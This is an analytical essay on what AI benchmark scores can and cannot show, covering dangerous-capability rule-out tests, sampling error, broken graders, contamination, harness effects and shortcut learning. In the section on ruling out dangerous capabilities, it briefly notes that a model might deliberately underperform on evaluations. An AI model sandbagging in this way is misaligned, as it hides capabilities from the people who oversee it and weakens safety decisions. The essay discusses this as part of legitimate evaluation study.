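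λ is the smallest sum of source and target error rates that a single filter can achieve. Suppose the original filter gets 5 percent of the first users' emails wrong, the largest gap is 10 points, and the best single filter gets 2 percent wrong on both the source and the target, so λ is 4 points. Leaving aside the sampling allowance, the new user can expect an error rate of at most 5 + 10 + 4 = 19 percent.

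Now suppose that newsletters make up 30 percent of everyone's email, and that the first users want them while the new user considers them all spam. Any filter will misclassify each newsletter for one side or the other, so the combined error is at least 30 percent, and the limit rises to at least 45 percent. Comparing the two piles of email wouldn't reveal this disagreement, because the emails are the same as before and aren't labeled as spam or wanted.

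The same problem arises with benchmarks. A benchmark score gives the source error, and a collection of target tasks allows a comparison of the two sets of questions. But λ includes the best filter's error on the target. Calculating that error requires correct answers to target tasks, and someone who had those answers could test the model on the target tasks directly. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that a large λ can prevent good performance on the target even when the two sets of inputs don't differ.

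A medical benchmark might present a case and reward the model for choosing a diagnosis from four options, while in a clinic the right response to the same description would be to order another blood test. A model that always answers with a diagnosis would do well on the benchmark and badly in the clinic.

Nobody can put useful numbers into this bound for a large language model. Such a model can represent so many ways of answering that two of them would probably agree on every benchmark question and disagree on every target question. Then ½*d* would equal 1, and the bound would show only that the error rate is no higher than 100 percent. The bound is also an upper limit, so a model may do much better than it suggests. It still helps identify what a claim about the target has to assume. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) makes the general point that guarantees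 are impossible without some restriction on how the source and target differ. That restriction has to come from knowledge of the tasks, since a benchmark score can't supply it.

### Ruling out dangerous capabilities

The difference between a pass and a fail has practical consequences in AI safety. Several developers have published safety frameworks that specify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the developer will apply if a model has them. Testing directly for such a capability can be slow, expensive and dangerous. For example, finding out for certain whether a model could improve a state's biological weapons would require running something close to a weapons program.

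Developers therefore often use easier tests that any model with the dangerous capability should be able to pass. If the model fails, they can rule the capability out without testing it directly. If it passes, they can't rule the capability out, but they haven't shown that the model is dangerous, because a harmless model might pass too. Some developers also build in extra warning, such as the "alert threshold" described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which gives early signs of danger before a model reaches the capability level.

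Anthropic reasons this way in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic describes its "rule-out" evaluations as early proxies for each capability threshold. One threshold is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.5 roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic would have ruled out this ability, so Anthropic could no longer use a low score to rule it out.

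Anthropic then relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily for programming. None of them thought it could fully automate such a job, and the company concluded that the model was below the threshold. Their agreement is some evidence, since they had seen the model fail at real work. But they were judging their own employer's product, and their opinion of how well it would do at weeks of independent research is also a proxy.

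One of the biology tests in the same system card has two thresholds. If a model scores below 50 percent on long virology tasks, Anthropic rules out the capability to give significant help with such weapons to people with basic technical training. If it scores above 80 percent, Anthropic rules the capability in, and if it scores in between, Anthropic tests further. Opus 4.5 scored 84.5 and 91.2 percent on the two tasks, with five attempts allowed, and Anthropic released it with the corresponding safeguards. This policy is sensible even if the upper threshold isn't a sufficient proxy in the strict sense, because applying unneeded safeguards is a much less serious mistake than wrongly ruling the capability out.

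Another test in that system card consists of unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms. Anthropic expects models that do badly on it to be unable to help with inventive biological weapons, but it does not know what score should count as a pass. People with biology doctorates averaged 14 percent on some of the questions, and Opus 4.5 scored 52.4 percent on the test. Anthropic calls the test a weak signal and doesn't treat it as strong grounds for ruling anything out.

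The system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) is even more explicit, describing two biology tests as "necessary but insufficient" early indicators of relevant skills. In one, the model studies measurements of RNA sequences and designs new ones. On average, Opus 5 performed better than at least three-quarters of the 57 people who had taken the test. In the other, it predicted which modified viral shells would assemble correctly, and did better than a simple use of a specialized protein model. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 5 could not replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon.

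Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 5 is consistent with its description of the tests, since passing an insufficient test doesn't establish the capability. But the passes can't support the conclusion either, so Anthropic relied on signs that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, was still stronger in this area. The conclusion about Opus 5 is therefore only as secure as the one about Mythos 5.

The word "necessary" may also be too strong. Anthropic explains that designing biological sequences contributes to many of the ways someone could develop such a weapon. If it does not contribute to all of them, a model could fail the RNA test and still help with one of the others. A team could also pair the model with specialized software that makes up for its weakness.

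Failure on a task closer to the danger is easier to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in an earlier model, and that these limit its ability to replace scarce experts. OpenAI reasons similarly in its system card for GPT-5.6 (2026), which places the models below its highest risk level for cybersecurity. Two of them could find software vulnerabilities and write pieces of an attack, but this was not enough to show that they could carry out a complete attack on their own, and in testing they could not.

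Some critics complain that developers don't explain how they draw conclusions from scores. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, OpenAI's o3 model did well on one biology test and matched or clearly beat experts on three others, yet OpenAI judged it to be below the high-risk threshold without saying what result would have changed its mind. The essay adds that the scores seem to suggest o3 has dangerous abilities. It is right that scores like these can't rule out such abilities, but its stronger claim may go too far if an incapable model could also have passed.

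In tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, teams of specialists worked with the model on difficult biology problems, and none of their reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not reach the threshold for new weapons, but asks what higher number would have counted as reaching it. Unless that number is fixed in advance, a developer can explain away each new pass by pointing to something the model still can't do. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that Google could not rule out that its Gemini 4 Argon model had reached various thresholds.

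Failing a proxy rarely proves that a model is incapable. In the numerical example, a fail left a 3 percent chance that the model was capable, which might be acceptable for tax returns but is high for help with a biological weapon. If testers do not bring out everything a model can do, or if the model deliberately underperforms, capable models will fail more often and a fail will be weaker evidence. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic tried to reduce this risk by revising its prompts after studying failures, using versions of the model trained without safeguards so that they would not refuse, and reporting the highest score that any version achieved.

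## Checking the score on the benchmark's own terms

A developer who rules out a dangerous capability because of a low score and a buyer who picks a model because of a high one are both trusting the score to be accurate. But a score can misstate how well a model does even on the kind of task the benchmark tests. A model that gets 60 percent on a 500-item coding benchmark may have been lucky with the questions, lost points to broken tests or seen some of the answers in training. If it would get only 50 percent on new tasks of the same kind, the 60 percent can't support a claim about its coding ability in general.

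### Sampling error

Suppose the model tried each of the 500 items once and got 300 right. If the items are independent draws from a large population of similar questions, the standard error (roughly how far a sample's score tends to be from the population's) is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 56 to 64 percent, so a rival that scores 62 percent may be no better. Small benchmarks are much less precise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a set of 43 research-level mathematics problems, of which the institute keeps 41 private for testing. A model that solves 60 percent of 41 problems has a standard error of nearly 8 points.

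These standard errors concern new questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the model's performance on the benchmark's own items, from generalized accuracy, the expected performance that a generalization inference is about. Even benchmark accuracy is uncertain, because a language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

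Let W be the average variance of the model's results on a single question from run to run, and B the variance between questions in its chance of success. With n questions and K runs of each, the squared standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: W / (nK)

generalized accuracy: (B + W/K) / n

If a model always gets the same 300 questions right and the same 200 wrong, its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 60 percent. As an estimate of its accuracy on new questions, that score has a standard error of 2.2 points, which testers can reduce by adding questions but not by repeating the test. If a model instead has a 60 percent chance of getting every question right, ten runs reduce the standard error from 2.2 to 0.7 points, both for its accuracy on these 500 questions and for its accuracy on new ones.

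Keller and colleagues applied this distinction to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a selection of GPQA's science questions; BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, which has questions in many languages. They used generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each language model's capability and each question's difficulty, much as Recht and colleagues did for image classifiers.

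According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to the ordinary averages but with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, some of which the tester can check. On GPQA-Diamond, the usual standard error was valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. The same results can therefore show a clear difference between two models on the fixed questions without showing which would do better on new ones.

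The mixed models also showed differences that don't appear in the average scores. The language models scored about 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, their results on each question were more consistent from run to run but varied more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore help more on the logic task, and extra questions would help more on the table task. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

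Rankings can be even less certain than scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that for several benchmarks of AI agents (models that take actions in multi-step tasks), the 95 percent interval for the variance between models includes zero. This means the results are consistent with no true difference between the models. The models may still differ, but these results give a reader little reason to prefer the one at the top of the table.

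### Faulty items and graders

Adding questions doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. In 2026, OpenAI and Epoch AI found far more errors in three leading benchmarks than their users had assumed.

Two of the benchmarks test programming. Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code, writes a change, and succeeds if the modified code passes hidden tests. OpenAI created this set of 500 tasks in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI later audited the set in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026).

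| Benchmark | How reviewers chose what to check | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs | Serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks |
| SWE-bench Pro, 731 public tasks | 286 tasks that an automated filter flagged | 200 broken tasks according to AI agents and a researcher, 249 according to engineers |
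| FrontierMath, 350 problems | An AI-assisted review of the whole benchmark, then a human review | Errors in 42%, leading Epoch AI to correct 135 problems and remove 12 |

Many of the faulty programming tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. The tests for one task in SWE-bench Verified import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different function name fails. For another task, the tests check fixes for three separate problems, but the description covers only one.

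The 59.4 percent is the share of faulty tasks among those OpenAI checked, which were only tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4 percent of the full 500. If the rest are sound, a model that solves everything except those 82 scores 83.6 percent. The best published score had reached 80.9 percent, so there was little room left to measure further progress.

OpenAI's selection was also bound to miss most tasks with the opposite fault, tests so loose that bad solutions pass. Because o3 would probably have passed these tasks consistently, OpenAI would not have checked them. The audit is therefore good evidence that some scores were too low, but it can't show whether loose tests made others too high.

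OpenAI did look for loose tests in SWE-bench Pro. Engineers considered them the most common issue for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks; in the agent review, the figure was 4.1 percent. The benchmark's top score, 80.3 percent, also suggests that broken tasks can add points. It means the model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. It may have benefited from loose tests, guessed details that the description left out, or remembered the original fix.

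A simple calculation shows how a faulty grader can push scores either way. Let *a* be the true share of tasks a model solves, *s* the share of correct solutions the grader rejects, and *l* the share of wrong solutions it accepts:

observed score = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)l

Suppose the grader rejects 15 percent of correct solutions and accepts 10 percent of wrong ones. A model that solves 70 percent of the tasks then scores 62.5 percent, and one that solves 30 percent scores 32.5, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 30. To estimate both error rates, a tester has to check random samples of both passes and fails.

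FrontierMath's errors mostly lowered scores, since a model gets credit on a problem with a wrong answer key, like the one about Tina's sodas, only if it makes the same mistake. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gave the original estimate that 7 percent of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. After the June correction, scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relayed Epoch AI's posts. The old scores therefore gave roughly the right ranking but understated how well models could do on the benchmark.

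### Contamination

A score can also be too high because of contamination, which means that the model's training data included test items or close copies of them. SWE-bench tasks come from public code that many developers use to train models, so models can easily learn the original fixes. OpenAI suspected contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify. The model's reasoning included the possibility that a later version of the software might have introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, so contamination may have offset some of the points lost to faulty tests.

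The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. *No Memorization, No Detection* uses this method as a check on models it contaminated itself, because it has their training data. Outsiders usually don't have a model's training data. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that word matching misses paraphrases and translations.

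Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much contamination developers' filters miss. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", which pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. For example, a test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and a training document contains another function for the same job. They then ran several developers' published filters on these duplicates, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of them.

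Other methods need only the model. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) describes two that use the probabilities a model assigns to words. One uses the probabilities of all the words in a test question, and the other, Min-k%, uses only those of the least likely words. Both assume that a model assigns higher probabilities to text it was trained on. But a document that appeared once among billions in training has little effect on these probabilities, and a capable model may also assign high probabilities to the words of a question it has never seen.

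Models that reason at length before answering are even harder to check for contamination. Some detectors treat answers that hardly vary between attempts as a sign of memorization. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) suggests that reasoning models instead learn the method behind the solutions they train on, so they also do well on similar unseen questions. The detector then finds no gap between the seen and unseen questions. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods that use only a model's answers sometimes had a higher rate of false alarms than of correct detections.

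A tester can also try to get the model to recite the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per SWE-bench task, varying its approach. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's ID number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen those tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. A model may also have learned from a fix it can't recite.

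What, then, does a report of "no contamination found" mean? Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how much contamination a given check could have missed. They define a detector's efficacy, *e*, as the difference between its average reading on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of its readings on unseen items. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting contamination, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the contaminated share of the benchmark must be at least about

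2.486 / (e√m)

where *m* is the number of items checked. With 500 items and an efficacy of 0.5, that is 22 percent. If the model would otherwise have got half of those contaminated items right and now gets all of them right, its score is 11 points too high, and the check could easily miss it.

The formula is only a rough guide. At the small sample sizes it gave, it failed in all nine setups that had passed the researchers' validity checks. Simulating the actual test worked better. Real checks are often unreliable too. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues (2026) in which only 201 of 335 checks gave the right conclusion.

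How much contamination raises a score depends on the benchmark and the stage of training. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half a benchmark's items and tested it on both halves. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, exact copies added 17 points on the items the model had seen and 9 on the others. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, exact and reworded copies each added about 20 points on both halves. By contrast, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites work on code models in which contamination during initial training had a limited effect after further training.

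Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic level of contamination. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items are semantic duplicates. When they trained three models with duplicates at that rate, scores on unseen MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points. But their search of Olmo 3's data had found no duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment shows what this much contamination could do and doesn't measure how inflated any published score is.

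The gains extended to unseen items, so such a score could accurately reflect performance on new questions of the same kind and still be misleading about reasoning elsewhere. Performance on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve, although the comparison for MuSR was weak because Olmo 3 already scored close to chance on the related benchmark.

Keeping questions secret prevents exact copies from leaking, but similar problems can still turn up in the training data. PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that NIST launched a program in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't access. Other private benchmarks may be accessible to some developers. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

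### The model and its harness

Even when a benchmark's questions are sound and haven't leaked, a score applies to a specific version of a model run in a specific harness. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI measured about 10 percent in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and that the problem set had changed between the two tests, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

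The harness can affect a score as much as the version does. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which adding missing tools raised agents' performance by more than 10 percent. They also found tests that counted a refusal as a failure and time limits that cut off slower agents. Evaluators can tell whether an agent failed for lack of ability or because of the test setup only by reading the records of what it did.

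ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of puzzle benchmarks from the organization ARC Prize, produced an especially large difference. A model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and its score depends on how efficiently it solves them compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

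| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the Standard harness. Reasoning effort made a large difference only in the Standard harness, where Astra did worse on "low" than on "none".

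In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained how this can happen, using its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game repeatedly while losing its record of what it had tried. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's own results for Astra fit it.

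Astra's 62.7 percent supports claims about how it compares with other models in the same minimal harness. Its 99.9 percent supports a claim about how well it plays these games with OpenAI's own memory features, which is more useful to someone who will use those features. The 99.9 percent can't be compared with another model's score in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage had made this mistake by comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 against 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

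Using the same harness for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison of their abilities. A model trained to rely on saved reasoning loses more in the Standard harness than one trained to write notes. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI prefers the settings its customers use. To find out which model plays best when each has a suitable harness, testers would have to run the competing models with their own providers' features too.

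## Checking how the model reached its answers

Even an accurate score can mislead, because a model can reach right answers by a method that doesn't work outside the benchmark. ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rule as well as the answer.

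In one puzzle the answer is the color in the middle of a row. OpenAI's o3 wrote that the rule was to return the middle item. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the rarest colors, sorted them by the numbers that stood for them, and took the one with the second-smallest number. That rule fit the examples and happened to give the right grid, so the answer earned full credit. The rule would fail on a row of three different colors if the middle color had the highest number.

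Claude's rule is a shortcut, and nobody could have known that from the output grid alone.

### An argument test that BERT passed without the arguments

A well-known early case involves BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tested it on a set of short arguments. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the model has to choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

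In an earlier competition, only one entry had scored above 60 percent, and guessing would score 50. BERT's best run scored 77 percent, and untrained people averaged 80. Niven and Kao were surprised, because such items require knowledge about monopolies and search engines that nobody had given BERT.

"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" tested BERT on choosing which of two assumptions makes a reason support a claim, and found that it relied on words in the assumptions, especially "not". In 64 percent of items, only one of the two assumptions contained "not", and that assumption was right 61 percent of the time. To check whether BERT was using such cues, the researchers retrained it with parts of each argument missing. They then built a balanced test by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated and the answer switched. For example, when the claim changes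 from "Google is not a harmful monopoly" to "Google is a harmful monopoly", the right assumption becomes that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each assumption is right once and wrong once in the balanced test, so a model can't identify the right one from its wording alone.

| What BERT was shown | Best run, original test | Best run, balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and assumptions | 77.0% | 53.3% |
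| Reason and assumptions | 75.0% | 50.2% |
| Claim and assumptions | 73.2% | 51.8% |
| Assumptions only | 71.2% | 50.2% |

BERT scored 71 percent when it was given only the assumptions, though nobody can judge an argument from those alone. It must have combined many cues to reach that score, because a model that used only the word "not" would have scored about 52 percent on the test, where "not" was a weaker cue than in the training items.

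Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The evidence is strong that its 77 percent score did not measure that ability. The evidence is weaker on what BERT could have learned from better data, because a model can do well on training items full of cues without learning much else. When they trained it on balanced items, BERT beat chance, but they attributed this to other word patterns.

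### Exams made for people

People's 80 percent score on the argument test presumably did reflect some understanding of arguments, so nearly equal scores meant different things. Exams have the same problem. In 2023 OpenAI compared GPT-4 with human candidates on many exams and reported that it scored around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify. Eric Martínez later re-analyzed that percentile and argued that it was too high because the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam and were retaking it.

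A corrected percentile doesn't settle whether passing means the same thing for a model as for a person. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that bar exam results encourage misplaced trust. They mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. Those lawyers trusted a model too much, but the incident doesn't show that an exam score was the reason.

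Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Suppose a haiku is a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and that people who get this wrong believe either that the pattern is 5-8-5 or that any three-line poem is a haiku. Then asking someone whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is enough to test their understanding. Everyone with either misunderstanding will say yes, so anyone who says no must understand.

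More formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct one. *F_h* is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A *keystone set* S is a smallest set of examples for which

if *f* is in *F_h* and *f*(x) = *f\**(x) for every x in S, then *f* = *f\**

For people, passing a keystone set is sufficient evidence of understanding. But a model that said no to every poem would also pass the haiku question. If models have misunderstandings that people never have, they can pass the keystone set and still get other examples wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call those wrong answers "potemkins", after the fake villages of Russian legend. They write that keystones are a valid test for models if models interpret concepts in the same set of ways as people. A weaker condition would be enough, that every misunderstanding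 a model might have leads to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tests for potemkins in two ways. In the first, seven models (Llama-3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) had to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right, and then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

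| Task | Published potemkin rate | Range across models | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 | about 28% |
| Write an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 40% |

The published rate for the first task is double the share of wrong answers, so that guessing gives a rate of 1. The doubling makes this task look like the hardest of the three, though the models made fewer mistakes on it than on the others. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

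The second method needs no human graders. After answering a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, a model writes related questions and answers them. It then grades those answers in a separate conversation. Each model also writes and grades slightly wrong answers, to catch models that approve everything. Across nine models (the original seven plus o1-mini and o3-mini), the grade differed from the expected one about 31 percent of the time. The published rate of 0.62 is double that figure.

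Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because it misses cases where a model approves its own mistake. But it also counts every slip as a misunderstanding. In their example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then disagreed with that answer when grading it. A person who understands what third cousins are could make the same mistake by miscounting generations.

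The bigger weakness is the assumption that people who can define a concept can also apply it. Students memorize definitions they can't apply, which is why exams rarely consist only of definitions. Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed this by adding correctly answered classification questions to the keystone set, and found only modest gains in how often a model then got all ten further questions right. That is a demanding standard, because a model with 90 percent accuracy on independent questions would get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time. The researchers also give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they report no error rates for people on the same tasks, so the study can't show how much weaker a correct definition is as evidence of understanding when it comes from a model.

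All nine models are also well over a year older than the strongest systems of 2026, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current models. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on the rates. It implies that anyone who interprets a model's exam result as they would a student's has to justify doing so.

### Whether a test measures the same thing in people and models

Psychologists have a name for the condition that such a person needs. A test has *measurement invariance* if two test takers with the same ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues give the formal version as

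F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where X is the set of answers, ξ the underlying trait, y a given level of that trait, g the group, and F the distribution of answers. If this fails for people and models, equal scores don't indicate equal ability.

Nobody can observe ξ directly, so researchers fit a statistical model to each group's answers and compare the results. For item *i*, a simple one is

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

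Here λ_i (the "loading") is how strongly the answer reflects the trait, α_i is the item's baseline, and ε_i is noise. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of water and energy saving that compared groups of people, sets out the usual sequence of checks. The researchers check that the same items belong together in both groups, then that the loadings match, and then that the baselines match. They can compare the groups' average levels of the trait only if all three conditions hold.

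For exams, where answers are right or wrong, researchers usually compare how difficult each question is for the two groups. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a mathematics test taken by native English speakers and people learning English. In the simplest model, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is ability and b is the question's difficulty. Suppose a wordy problem has a difficulty of 0 for native speakers and 1 for learners. If a native speaker and a learner both have a mathematical ability of 1, the native speaker has a 73 percent chance of solving it and the learner has a 50 percent chance, a gap that their mathematical ability doesn't explain.

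Personality tests are far from invariant between people and models. These questionnaires include reversed items, so someone who agrees that they are outgoing should disagree that they are quiet. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. In people, scores on the ordinary and reversed items correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82. In the models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so a model that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Response habits like this accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people's. An average score can hide these habits, because agreeing with everything puts a model near the middle of the scale, where many people also score.

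The evidence on school exams is less direct. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models preserve much of the order of difficulty that people experience, though how much varies widely between subjects and tests. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tested 18 models and found none reliable enough to stand in for human test takers when trying out new questions. Both papers test whether models can imitate students, rather than measuring the models' own ability. Still, if a question that most students find hard is easy for a model, we can't infer from the model's total which easier questions it would miss.

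Invariance can also fail between two models. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. A model that gains ten percentage points in law and loses ten in chemistry answers about 146 more questions correctly, but this higher total doesn't show that studying law made it more intelligent.

Testing for invariance requires a sample of test takers from each group, and it isn't clear what a sample of language models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from the same few original models. Invariance matters little to someone who has already checked that models' scores predict the outcome they care about. It is essential when a claim interprets a model's score by what that score would mean for a person, as in "this model knows as much law as a good graduate".

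### When a model fails for the wrong reason

People who worry about shortcuts can make the opposite mistake of underestimating a model. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers are quick to explain away a model's successes but tend to accept its failures as evidence that it lacks the ability. A model can fail a test despite having the ability being tested, much as a nervous student can fail an exam despite knowing the material.

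One cause is an extra demand in the task. To find out whether a model is sensitive to English grammar, a tester can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The tester can also check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability to. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Hu and Frank in which the second method often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar is a separate skill, and some models that lacked it still favored grammatical sentences.

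Comparisons with people can be unfair in a similar way. In one study, people did better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. In another study, Lampinen gave models a few examples first, and they did as well as people or better.

A model may also need more computation than the test allows. One experimental model can process a sentence repeatedly before it answers. It had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for glow sticks because "the ___ were too big". After a few passes it favored "jars", and after more passes it favored "glow sticks", the correct answer. A low score on a test that requires an immediate answer doesn't rule out the ability, but it shows how the model will perform for someone who can't wait.

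A tester can easily excuse any failure by blaming an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. The explanation is convincing when the tester names the obstacle, removes it, and sees performance improve while the ability stays the same. The obstacle also has to be irrelevant to the claim being made about the model. If the claim is that a model would work in a clinic whose software accepts only answers in a certain format, failing to produce that format counts against the claim, because the model would fail there too.

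Millière and Rathkopf also warn against treating a method as inferior just because people wouldn't use it. A model can add if it has its own general method, but not if it relies on a huge table of memorized sums, because it would fail on numbers missing from the table. By the same standard, Claude's rule about rare colors is a shortcut because it fails on other rows, whether or not people would use it.

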